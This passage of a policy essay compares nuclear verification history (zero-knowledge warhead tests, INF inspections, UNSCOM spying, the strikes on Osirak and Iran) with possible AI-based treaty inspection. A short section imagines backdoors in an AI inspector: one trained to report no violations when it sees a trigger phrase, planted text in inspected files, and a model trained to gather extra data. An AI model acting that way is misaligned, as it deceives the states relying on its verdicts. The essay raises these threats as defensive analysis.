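Simple electronics make all of this easier, because inspectors can recognise an alteration only if they understand the original. CIVET's main processor was a basic chip, and inspectors could examine its maker's specification, down to the pattern of metal connections. Vanier and colleagues suggest choosing the other chips at random from a large batch and destroying some of them to look for hidden functions. But even simple software can be written to deceive. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write harmless-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and the 2015 contest was about a hypothetical information barrier.

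### A test that never records the secret

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in *Nature* a way to check warheads without ever recording their secret design. They adapted the idea of a zero-knowledge proof to physical objects.

A source fires neutrons through the object at an array of detectors. Parts that block more neutrons produce lower counts, so the counts form a picture rather like an X-ray. Before the test, the inspected state secretly loads each detector with the number that would bring a real warhead's count up to a fixed total.

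For example, suppose the two sides agree on a total count of 10,000 for every detector. If a real warhead lets 3,000 neutrons through to one detector, the inspected state preloads that detector with a count of 7,000. If it lets 8,000 through to another, the preload there is 2,000. A real warhead then brings both detectors to about 10,000, and the inspectors see a flat picture with no trace of the design. *ZKPs* (2020) explains the same principle using photographic film, in which a negative image and a positive one add up to an even grey.

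The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. A neutron count with an average of *N* typically varies by about √*N*, so a total of 10,000 should vary by about 100. If the first detector's preload were exactly 7,000, only the 3,000 neutrons from the test would vary, so the total would vary by about 55, compared with about 89 at the second detector. Inspectors who repeated the test often enough could reconstruct the picture from these differences. The preloads must therefore vary randomly in the same way as neutron counts, so that the total at every detector varies by about 100.

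A fake that let 3,300 neutrons through at the first point would give a total of 10,300, which exceeds the expected number by three times the usual variation. Chance alone produces a deviation that large in about one detector in 370, so inspectors using a large array would have to look for a pattern rather than react to a single odd reading.

The inspected state could also cheat by preparing the preloads to fit a fake. To prevent this, it brings two sets of preloaded detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use on the trusted warhead and which on the object being tested. If both sets fit the real warhead, the fake shows up. If one set fits the fake, there is a 50% chance that the inspectors put it in front of the wrong object and see two uneven pictures. The cheat's chance of surviving *n* independent rounds is 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in 1,000 after 10 rounds and one in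 a million after 20. (*ZKPs* describes 50% as the probability that the objects are identical after one test, which is a different thing.)

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) took the idea further. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed a related method that encrypts the measurement physically. I-Connect007's *How to Dismantle a Nuclear Bomb* describes a test of this method on a 15-metre neutron beam line. The beam passed through an object and then through a filter that scrambled the signal before it reached a detector. Molybdenum and tungsten stood in for the materials of a warhead. If a trusted warhead and a second object give the same scrambled signal through the same filter, inspectors can conclude that they match without learning what either contains.

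The MIT researcher Areg Danagoulian sums up the attraction in I-Connect007's *For Nuclear Weapons Reduction, a Way to Verify Without Revealing*: "You can hack electronics, but you can't hack physics." That is only partly reassuring, because people still have to handle the equipment. According to an article on the engineering site GlobalSpec, inspectors can't examine the preloads, the loading process or the detectors in the 2014 method, which makes the result harder to trust. The random swap partly addresses this problem, but someone could still have altered the detectors. Both methods also need one warhead that everyone accepts as real.

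### From warheads to AI

No state appears to have used an information barrier or a zero-knowledge test on warheads under a treaty in force. The Trilateral Initiative came closest, and its draft legal agreement had reached a ninth version by 2001. Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, think the agreement could still serve as a model. Specialists were still practising warhead checks in 2026, in a tabletop exercise at a workshop described in VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026). The precedent therefore shows what engineers can build, but not how rival governments behave when a warhead fails the test.

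The protection against leakage should carry over to AI fairly well. The black half of TRIS, with its fixed messages, does much the same job as the filter in Rowstron's system that passes only four answers. Both are simple enough to check in full and don't depend on the complexity of the equipment behind them.

The reasons for trusting a warhead test's verdict apply much less well to an AI inspector. A warhead test applies one fixed rule, and the whole TRIS program fits on a one-megabyte chip. The weights of a leading AI model take up about a million times as much space, and nobody can read them line by line to find out how the model will behave. If both states designed the model together, they could use a hash to confirm that they had identical copies, which is easier than comparing chips. But identical copies would share any hidden fault, so examining many of them would reveal no more than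 examining one.

The worst case for an AI inspector resembles the Russian reviewers' radioactive label. Someone could train the inspector to report no violations whenever it reads a certain phrase, and tests on known violations would miss this unless they happened to include the phrase. Text planted in the inspected files could have a similar effect even on an honestly trained model, whereas a plutonium sample offers far fewer ways to influence the rule that judges it.

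Cankaya responds by abandoning shared digital equipment, and would also distrust a rival's software unless someone can formally verify it. The audit room so needs several computers, whereas TRIS is a single device from the inspected state. Cankaya admits that the room's programmable parts will be larger and easier to attack than the simple network taps.

Cryptographic commitments between rivals may be easier to transfer to AI inspection. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype warhead-tracking system that combines hash functions, including the Russian standard GOST, so that neither side has to rely entirely on the other's cryptography. Two states could protect their commitments to AI code and logs in the same way.

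The template method could work better for AI than for warheads. A hash of an approved model's weights is an exact template that needs no allowance for measurement error, so an inspector could use it to confirm that a data centre was running that model. But the inspector would also have to establish that nothing forbidden was running. In the 2009 exercise, the inspectors scanned all the other containers with ordinary detectors, because an empty container has no secrets to protect. An AI inspector would have to search the rest of a data centre from behind the barrier too, because it holds many other secrets, and the forbidden projects may not resemble any template.

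## Foreign inspectors at missile plants and in Iraq

The warhead devices show little about how governments treat real inspectors, but two other cases show more. American inspectors spent 21 years at the gate of a missile factory in Russia, with one serious crisis. United Nations inspectors spent about seven years in Iraq. American intelligence services used their work to spy, and the inspectors left just before the United States and Britain bombed the country.

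### Three inspections or seven

In 1963 Moscow and Washington argued over whether a nuclear test ban should allow three inspections a year or seven. The inspections were meant to catch secret explosions. Seismographs could detect a tremor but couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send teams to the sites of suspicious tremors.

*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes an American proposal of 1960 to inspect about 30% of the unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union, or roughly 20 a year. In the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, an American negotiator recalls offering one inspection for every five tremors, which came to 12 a year if the Soviet estimate of 60 tremors was right. The United States then lowered its request to between eight and ten, and finally to seven.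 Seismologists could estimate the number of tremors, but their science could not determine what share to inspect.

The Soviet figure had even less to do with earthquakes. Nikita Khrushchev thought inspections unnecessary and offered two or three only to reach an agreement, as he wrote in reply to Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*. He considered any more than three tantamount to spying. He also believed the Americans had already come down to his number. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, their negotiator Arthur Dean had discussed the number in two informal conversations without an interpreter. The Soviet side understood him to mean two to four, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

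In February 1963 William Foster, who ran the US disarmament agency, expected 40 to 50 unidentified tremors a year and thought intelligence could explain perhaps half of them, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Suppose 20 suspicious tremors remain, and inspectors visit some of the sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. Their chances of catching at least one test are as follows.

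| Secret tests among the 20 tremors | 3 inspections | 7 inspections | 10 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| 2 | 28% | 59% | 76% |
| 5 | 60% | 92% | 98% |

Whether a 60% chance of catching a series of five tests is enough depends on how much a government fears those tests and how much it wants the treaty. Foster thought six inspections a year would be acceptable, but American policy still called for ten.

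Some of the doubt was also mistaken. In 1959 the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that the Soviet Union and China probably had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales explain that by the early 1970s seismologists knew the true number was about zero.

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The treaty signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Nuclear states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a full ban as well as Washington had wanted in 1963. Daley recommends that states test AI monitoring together before their negotiating positions harden. Joint testing would help with errors like Romney's, but the two governments would still have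 to decide how much doubt to accept.

### At the factory gate

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them, according to figures in the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles were hard to tell apart because they had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars. One useful difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

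The solution, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, was to let up to 30 American inspectors live beside the factory and watch its exits day and night for up to 13 years. They could not enter the factory, but they could patrol the fence and weigh, measure and X-ray any railcar big enough to carry a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could also pick a missile and have its canister opened to check for a hidden SS-20.

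In return, Soviet inspectors watched a factory at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987. They used a measuring tape and a rod to check whether any cargo was as large as the missile's first stage. The Americans chose Magna for reciprocity, and the Soviet inspectors probably learned less there than the Americans did at Votkinsk. But the exchange gave each side a reason to treat the other's inspectors well. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Soviet officials often brought up how the Americans were treating the inspectors at Magna, and that the American commanders at Votkinsk flew to Utah to see for themselves.

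A nurse who worked at Votkinsk recalled that the 30 Americans there lived on about two and a half acres, had to request any outing a day in advance, and always had an escort. Military teams carried out the inspections for the first weeks, but by mid-September 1988 the site had 23 employees of a private contractor, Hughes, working under American officers.

Inspectors also visited other sites to check each side's initial declarations (baseline inspections), watch missiles being destroyed (elimination) and confirm that bases had stopped handling them (close-out). Each side could also make short-notice visits, 20 a year at first, then 15, then 10. The Federation of American Scientists gives the totals up to June 1994.

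| Kind of inspection | By the Soviet Union and Russia | By the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | 279 | 290 |
| Elimination | 109 | 137 |
| Short notice | 105 | 105 |
| Close-out | 27 | 100 |
| Baseline | 34 | 117 |
| Total | 554 | 749 |

Much of the difference arose because the Soviet Union had 133 sites to inspect and the United States had 31. Both sides had used every short-notice visit the treaty had allowed so far. The Soviet government, which had refused seven inspections a year in 1963, had accepted 20 a year by 1988.

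The State Department counted 851 American inspections and 540 by the other side over all 13 years. The figure of 540 is lower than the 1994 total, so a different definition of an inspection must have been used in 1994.

### The quarrel over the X-ray machine

The Americans considered their X-ray system, CargoScan, essential, but it wasn't working until 22 months after the treaty took effect. Soviet officials first had to approve its technical documents and operating procedures. In December 1989 the two governments signed a detailed agreement on equipment and procedures, and the Americans installed the last parts in January.

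According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials objected in February 1990 to the operating procedures, the X-ray safety rules and the storage of data on magnetic tape. The concern about tape is understandable, because an X-ray image might show much more of a missile than the length of one stage.

On 1 March a missile left the factory before the two sides had settled these questions. The Americans wanted to scan it, and the Soviet side refused. The two sides agreed to keep the railcar carrying it in a building under American observation. On 9 March Soviet officials removed the railcar, and two more left that day without a scan. The American secretary of state, James Baker, protested to his Soviet counterpart. Both governments sent experts, who agreed on changes after five days at the site. The scanner was in use by the end of the month.

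During the dispute, the inspectors used their right to open canisters to look inside the one on the first railcar before it left, so they did not depend entirely on the X-ray machine. An agreement on AI inspection would need a similar fallback for times when the automated inspector breaks down or the two sides disagree about how to run it.

*Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, argues that success in such disputes often depends more on politics than on technology. Technical fixes work best when both sides want to avoid a political fight, as they did in 1990.

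### After the inspectors left

The INF inspections ended on schedule in May 2001. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under START, a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, because the factory made Russia's mobile long-range missiles. Such missiles are hard to count once they leave the factory, and Brookings' *The End of START* notes that the inspectors gave Washington a good count.

By then Russia had foreign inspectors at its main missile factory but none of its own in the United States. The United States had stopped making its Peacekeeper missile in Utah and asked the Russian inspectors to leave, according to a Russian article translated in Watching America's *“Bulava” Was Left Unsupervised* (2009). When START expired in December 2009, Washington wanted to extend the inspections and Moscow refused, according to AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009). The next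 treaty, New START, only required each side to give notice within 48 hours when a missile left a factory.

The INF ban itself had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile's range was too short for the treaty to cover it. The Moscow Times' opinion article *Russia Denies It Violates the INF Treaty* suggested that Russia display the missile and explain how it worked. But in December 2018 Russia refused to let Americans inspect it, according to Reuters' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile at Heart of Nuclear Dispute* (2018). The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

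The old inspections might not have settled this dispute even if they had continued. The inspectors at Votkinsk looked for ballistic missiles at one factory, while the 9M729 was a cruise missile, and inspectors can't determine a missile's range by measuring its dimensions. The treaty's inspectors had done their narrow job well, but they couldn't check for a violation that the negotiators hadn't planned for, or keep both governments in the treaty after one stopped trusting the other.

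### Spying through UNSCOM

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make Iraq give up its weapons of mass destruction. Its inspectors oversaw the destruction of chemical weapons and long-range missiles, and exposed a secret biological weapons programme.

Iraq hid sites and records from UNSCOM, so inspectors had to search for them, and the search led to the forces guarding Saddam Hussein. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that UN inspectors secretly installed equipment in Iraq to intercept those forces' coded radio messages. The United States listened intermittently for nearly three years. According to the Arms Control Association, it gave UNSCOM's leaders the parts about weapons and kept the rest. American officials blamed Iraq for using the same organisations to protect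 its weapons and its government.

Gellman (1999) described a separate operation in *The Washington Post* that March, citing US government employees and classified documents. He wrote that American intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in UN teams for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. The Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises how this reportedly worked. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi sites, and in 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send the pictures to UNSCOM's Baghdad headquarters. They hid antennas in the equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders.

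How the United States used the information is less clear. The journalists Vest and Madsen (1999) wrote that the United States was gathering information for future bombing, but noted that newspapers disagreed about which agencies had taken part and how. An American official quoted by CBS News denied that any intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used in efforts to change Iraq's government. That denial would not cover the second operation Gellman described, which he said did not support UNSCOM.

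| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gained intelligence through UNSCOM's work | American officials acknowledged it | Documented |
| It kept intercepts that had nothing to do with weapons | Officials' accounts in the press | Documented, mostly through unnamed officials |
| It hid antennas in UNSCOM's equipment without telling UNSCOM | Government employees and documents cited by Gellman | Reported in detail, but different from what Washington had confirmed |
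| The CIA worked closely with UNSCOM as early as 1992 | Scott Ritter, a former inspector | Alleged |
| The information served to choose bombing targets or overthrow Saddam Hussein | Press reports, which conflict on details | Alleged, and officials denied the part about overthrowing him |

Iraq had long said that UNSCOM was an American intelligence operation. It also called some inspectors spies because their own countries still paid them, according to a *Boston Globe* article quoted by FAIR, a media-watch group. The accusation was partly true, but a government with weapons to hide had reason to make it whether or not it was true. The spying made the inspectors' requests for access harder to defend, but it did not show that Iraq had disarmed.

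In December 1998 UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was obstructing inspections. He did not report finding a new weapon. President Clinton announced air strikes on the basis of that report, Butler withdrew his inspectors for their safety, and American and British bombing followed, as FAIR recounts. Most details of the spying came out in the following weeks, too late for Iraq or the UN to demand better controls while the inspectors were there.

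### Why the two cases ended differently

Inspectors at Votkinsk had to distinguish two known missiles, which a single measurement could do. Inspectors in Iraq were looking for anything the government had hidden, so almost any office or radio message might be relevant. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between assurance and exposure. Better rules could have reduced it in Iraq but not removed it.

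The Soviet Union also had some control over what the Americans recorded. It approved CargoScan's documents and procedures, and it could stop the scans when it objected, as it did in March 1990. Iraq couldn't check the equipment that sent UNSCOM's pictures to Baghdad. UNSCOM apparently couldn't either, since by Gellman's account it didn't know about the antennas.

Because inspections were reciprocal, the Soviet Union could respond to abuse peacefully, by restricting the Americans at Votkinsk or complaining about conditions at Magna. Iraq had no inspectors in the United States, so its main response was to block access, which led to the bombing.

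The inspectors at Votkinsk worked openly for the American government. Soviet officials could assume that everything the inspectors saw would reach Washington, and limited what they could see. UNSCOM's inspectors officially served the United Nations, but some were still paid by their own governments, and the organisation depended on American technology. Because the inspectors were officially neutral, Iraq gave them access it would hardly have given American officers, and American intelligence used that access. An inspected state may therefore be safer with inspectors who openly work for its rival than with an international body that one member largely equips.

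### What a count of inspectors can show

Four researchers wrote *Who Watches?* during an online research sprint on arms control and AI, which Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre held in April 2026. The paper uses a dataset of 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements, dating from 1959 to 2015. In the two-party agreements, the parties almost always inspected each other, as at Votkinsk and Magna.

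International bodies ran only 21% of all the mechanisms but carried out 9 of the 13 kinds of challenge inspection, which a state can demand when it suspects a violation. They tended to have access to wider areas, while states inspecting each other examined particular items in more depth. The study concludes that an institution's credibility matters when states accuse each other.

That may be right, but 13 cases are few. Agreements with many members are also more likely to have an international body, so the number of members may explain the pattern. The dataset counts mechanisms rather than visits, so a procedure that inspectors used hundreds of times counts the same as one they never used. It also doesn't show which mechanisms worked.

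The researchers recommend that governments begin by overseeing AI laboratories directly and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Their data gives little support for the first step, because the two-party agreements in the dataset are between states, whereas a government overseeing a laboratory can usually rely on its own laws and courts.

### What an AI inspector would change

AI inspectors could make disputes like the one in 1963 easier to settle. Khrushchev feared that more visits would mean more spying, but a state might accept far more visits if each revealed only a short verdict. In the earlier example, visiting the sites of all 20 suspicious tremors would catch every secret test. The two governments would still have to decide which activities are suspicious enough to check and how many mistakes to tolerate.

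The inspected state could also wipe an AI inspector's machine after each visit, so that it kept no data from the inspection. But the antennas in Iraq were in the equipment that served the cameras, and filtering the AI's verdict wouldn't stop a radio hidden in the same cabinet from transmitting. To prevent this, the inspected state would have to supply the hardware or control every connection to it, as Cankaya proposes with optical links.

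The maker of an AI inspector might train it to collect extra information. An international body that used a model built mainly by one member would therefore have a weakness like that of UNSCOM, whose inspectors could have a second employer. A model that openly belongs to the inspecting state would be closer to the arrangement at Votkinsk, because the inspected state would know whom to guard against.

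Inspection at the factory gate may be the hardest part of the Votkinsk arrangement to copy. A missile threatened nobody until it left the factory, so inspectors could ignore almost everything inside. Cankaya's network taps similarly monitor what enters and leaves a group of AI chips, but an AI project can become dangerous without sending anything out. The intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, for example, would take place almost entirely inside the building. Inspectors also have no agreed measurement, comparable to the length of a rocket stage, for telling a dangerous AI project from a permitted one.

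Reciprocity should be easier to arrange between the United States and China, since both have large data centres. It could still lapse, as it did when the Peacekeeper factory stopped production. If one state moved its most advanced work to sites outside the agreement, the other would get little in return for accepting inspectors.

An AI inspector would not need to be evacuated before an attack, so the state under inspection would lose a warning sign. Butler's withdrawal of his staff in December 1998 was a visible sign that an attack might be close. A state with its own people inside a rival's data centre would have a similar reason to withdraw them before bombing it, but it could leave a copy of its software there.

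## Attacks on nuclear sites in Iraq and Iran, and the India–Pakistan pledge

Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 although inspectors had found nothing wrong there. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian uranium plants, some of which inspectors had visited days earlier. India and Pakistan have pledged not to attack each other's nuclear sites. They don't inspect each other's sites, and neither is known to have attacked one. The three cases differ in many other ways, so they are only weak evidence that a pledge protects a site better than inspection does.

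The inspectors in Iraq and Iran came from the IAEA. Its *safeguards* are a system of accounts, seals, cameras and visits meant to detect whether a state has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use.

### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s took less than two minutes to destroy Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the site was under safeguards. In the record of the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), Sigvard Eklund, the head of the IAEA, said that inspectors had checked the fuel in January and found none missing. They had planned another visit for early June but postponed it because of meetings in Vienna.

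Eklund described two ways Iraq could have cheated. It could have stolen the fuel, which was 93% enriched and so suitable for a bomb, or surrounded the reactor's core with a blanket of uranium, part of which would have turned into plutonium. Inspectors counted and identified the fuel elements to detect theft, and he expected them to notice a blanket just by looking. Israel also claimed to have destroyed a hidden laboratory under the reactor. Eklund replied that the inspectors knew the room, which housed the control rod machinery, and that nobody could have made plutonium there.

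Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, thought the inspections were too weak to rely on. Citing three French scientists, he said that Iraq could reject individual inspectors, that inspectors would visit only three or four times a year, with notice, and that they could examine only what Iraq had declared. Iraq had also kept inspectors out for a time in November 1980, early in its war with Iran.

Blum also argued that Iraq's purchases made sense only for a weapons programme. Iraq had plenty of oil and no nuclear power stations, yet it was stockpiling uranium. It had bought equipment for separating plutonium, and had insisted on weapons-grade fuel when France offered a safer kind called Caramel. None of this amounted to diversion. The inspectors could confirm that the fuel was in place in January, but this was weak evidence about what Israel feared, which was how Iraq would use the reactor in later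 years. A state worried about a rival's next AI project would have the same doubt after an inspection found the current one compliant.

Israel faced mostly diplomatic consequences for bombing an inspected site. All 15 members of the UN Security Council voted for *Resolution 487* (1981), which strongly condemned the attack as a threat to the whole safeguards system. It called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards and held that Iraq was entitled to redress, but imposed no sanctions. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, condemned the raid because Israel had not exhausted diplomacy, but stressed that the US alliance with Israel was unchanged. The IAEA's members suspended assistance to Israel, according to the UN General Assembly's *Resolution 36/27*, which also noted Israel's refusal to comply with the Council.

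### Whether the raid slowed Iraq down

Many American and Israeli officials later credited the raid with keeping Saddam Hussein from having a nuclear bomb by the Gulf War of 1991. The political scientist Dan Reiter disputes this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005). He argues that the reactor was poor at making plutonium, that inspectors or French technicians would have noticed any attempt to make it, and that France would then have cut off the fuel.

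Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made varied widely. Reiter says a very sophisticated bomb needs at least 5 kilograms, and the last column shows how long the reactor would have taken to make that much.

| Estimate by | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| The CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

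The CIA thought that a uranium blanket could raise plutonium output to 10 kilograms a year, but that the IAEA or the French would probably detect it. How much Iraq could have made undetected therefore depends largely on the inspections. Even at Israel's figure of 8 kilograms a year, Iraq could have made only 2 to 2.7 kilograms between visits three or four months apart. Reiter says the IAEA would have visited every two to four weeks, and that making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required moving highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times. Stealing the fresh fuel would have been quicker, and the French scientists cited by Blum believed Iraq already had enough of it for two bombs.

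After the raid, Saddam released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and put him to work on a secret weapons programme. According to Reiter, the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Some of that growth might have happened anyway, since Iraq was at war with Iran until 1988. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the treaty, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak had been destroyed while the secret work continued elsewhere.

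Reiter describes Jeremy Tamsett's opposing view that the raid delayed Iraq by forcing it to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, a harder route. Tamsett takes Iraq's failure to build a bomb by 1991 as proof of the delay. Reiter replies that Tamsett assumes Osirak could have produced 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, far above the other estimates, and that Iraq had not solved several bomb-design problems it would have faced on either route.

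Using new Iraqi sources, the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid pushed Iraq onto a slower technical path but also set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Reiter writes that Saddam had already ordered a bomb in 1979, though his source is Khidhir Hamza, a defector whose honesty others have questioned. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq meant to learn from Osirak and later acquire a better reactor outside safeguards. If so, Israel was partly right about Iraq's intentions, but its raid destroyed a reactor that inspectors could monitor and led to a programme hidden from them.

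The damage to inspection lasted. *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* (2025), by Darya Dolzikova of the British institute RUSI, notes that the IAEA's failure to discover the full extent of Iraq's programme weakened its standing in Washington. In March 2003 the agency correctly reported that there was no evidence Iraq had revived the programme, but the United States still invaded.

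### What inspectors could see in Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear work and accept much closer monitoring. Besides counting nuclear material, inspectors could follow uranium from the ore stage, measure enrichment with online monitors, and watch the workshops that made parts for *centrifuges*, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. A separate protocol gave them access to more places.

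The United States left the agreement in 2018. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran began abandoning its commitments in stages in May 2019 and stopped observing them altogether in February 2021. In June 2022 it removed the agreement's cameras and monitoring equipment. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants and measured the uranium there, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had built. They could therefore account for the declared stockpile much better than they could rule out a hidden plant.

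By 17 May 2025 Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, almost 50% more than the IAEA had reported in February, according to Fortune (2025). A bomb usually needs uranium enriched to about 90%, which is a short step from 60%. Iran officially replied that the treaty does not forbid 60% enrichment and that the IAEA was monitoring the whole stockpile. According to the news agency UNB, Iran's deputy foreign minister pointed out that 493 of the IAEA's 682 inspections across 32 states, or 72%, had taken place in Iran. That count indicates how closely inspectors watched the declared sites, but Iran could still have had undeclared ones.

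The IAEA's doubts mainly concerned sites that Iran had not declared. On 9 June the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, reminded its board that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three of them (IAEA, 2025). Iran blamed sabotage. On 12 June the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and said the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. Yet Dolzikova notes that the report behind this decision had found no credible sign of a current, undeclared nuclear weapons programme. An AI inspector that had to sum up those findings with one of four answers might have chosen "False", "Unsure" or "True", depending on the question's wording.

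### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined later. By 24 June they had damaged seven safeguarded facilities known to contain nuclear material. The IAEA's records make it possible to compare these sites with two that seem not to have been hit.

| Site | Inspection before the attack | Nuclear material | Attacked in June 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow and two Natanz enrichment plants | Last visits between 27 May and 11 June | Yes | Yes |
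| Four conversion and fuel plants at Isfahan | Under safeguards, with visits to two of them on 21 May and 9 June | Yes | Yes |
| Khondab research reactor | Visit on 14 May | No, still under construction | Yes |
| Centrifuge workshops | No monitoring since February 2021 | Not reported | Yes |
| Tehran research reactor | Visit on 18 May | Yes, including used fuel | No sign of it in satellite images |
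| Bushehr power station | Under safeguards | Yes | Not among the sites the IAEA lists as affected |

Recent inspection did not determine which sites survived. Inspectors had been at one of the Natanz plants two days before the attack began. They had visited the Tehran reactor and Khondab within a week of each other, but of the two, the attackers hit only Khondab.

On 12 June Iran told the IAEA that it was setting up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged a visit for the next day, but the attack prevented it. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it held any uranium.

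### After the inspectors left again

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025 for their safety, and on 2 July Iran suspended cooperation by law. In August Iran proposed that the agency apply case by case to visit undamaged sites, and that the two sides negotiate access to damaged ones after Iran submitted a report. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records the agency's objection that a state can't suspend its safeguards obligations. Inspectors returned to Bushehr later in August, but not to any of the plants that had held enriched uranium.

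The IAEA had estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the attack began. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in such material as roughly enough for one bomb, so after further enrichment the stockpile could have supplied about ten. Before the strikes, inspectors knew how much there was and where Iran kept it. The agency aims to check material of this kind every month, but by November 2026 it had been unable to do so for 17 months. The attackers had lost an independent source of information about the material they feared most, although the failure to verify the stockpile is not evidence that Iran diverted any of it.

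Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026 and struck more nuclear sites in the war that followed. Iran was negotiating with Washington at the time of both this attack and the one in June 2025, according to Dawn's *Iran denounces ‘political pressure’ from nuclear watchdog* (2026). In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In November the agency again reported that it could not rule out diversion of nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Bushehr was still the only site open to inspectors.

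The new war also gave Iran another reason to refuse inspections. Its deputy foreign minister said inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's other conditions had been met, the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported. That does not explain why undamaged sites were closed too, a point Grossi made to the Security Council, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Iran may be hiding something at those sites or withholding access as a bargaining chip. It may also think that inspection does not protect it. Its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, had asked what guarantee there was that cooperation would prevent another attack, and Dolzikova considers that a reasonable question.

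### Did inspection data guide the attackers?

Iran's leaders accused the IAEA of helping to bring about the June attack, partly by giving Israel a pretext with its report and the board's vote. Israel attacked the day after the vote, which lends the charge some support. But Israel said it acted on its own intelligence, and it could hardly have planned an operation of that size in one day.

The more serious accusation is that the agency shared secret information with Israel. Piers Robinson's *The IAEA and OPCW*, a blog post hostile to the agency, repeats the accusation but does not establish that it is true. The United States spied through the UN inspectors in Iraq, so such a thing can happen, but no reliable source shows that it happened in Iran.

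In the one documented lapse, two inspectors who visited Fordow on 14 May 2025 took some pages describing the plant's interior to Vienna instead of leaving them in the IAEA's office on site. The agency returned them on 26 May and said they contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. The strikes on Fordow came less than a month later, and in August Iran barred both inspectors. Iran's suspicion is understandable, but nobody has shown that the pages reached an attacker.

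The choice of targets doesn't show whether inspection data helped the attackers. They hit centrifuge workshops that inspectors had not monitored for over four years, which suggests the attackers had other sources. But the IAEA did monitor such workshops under the 2015 agreement, so old inspection data could have helped. Its public reports also gave the number and types of centrifuges at the enrichment plants. An AI inspector that sent out only a verdict would reveal much less. It could not hide the location of a large data centre, though, and an attacker may need little more than that to bomb it.

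Some critics blame the IAEA's software. ZNetwork's *Palantir’s Shadow War on Iran* cites a 2018 Bloomberg report that the agency used Mosaic, a program from the American company Palantir, to sort some 400 million items, including satellite photographs and social media posts, and to help plan unscheduled inspections. The Ron Paul Institute suggests that the June finding was based on the software's analysis, but its source is a blog.

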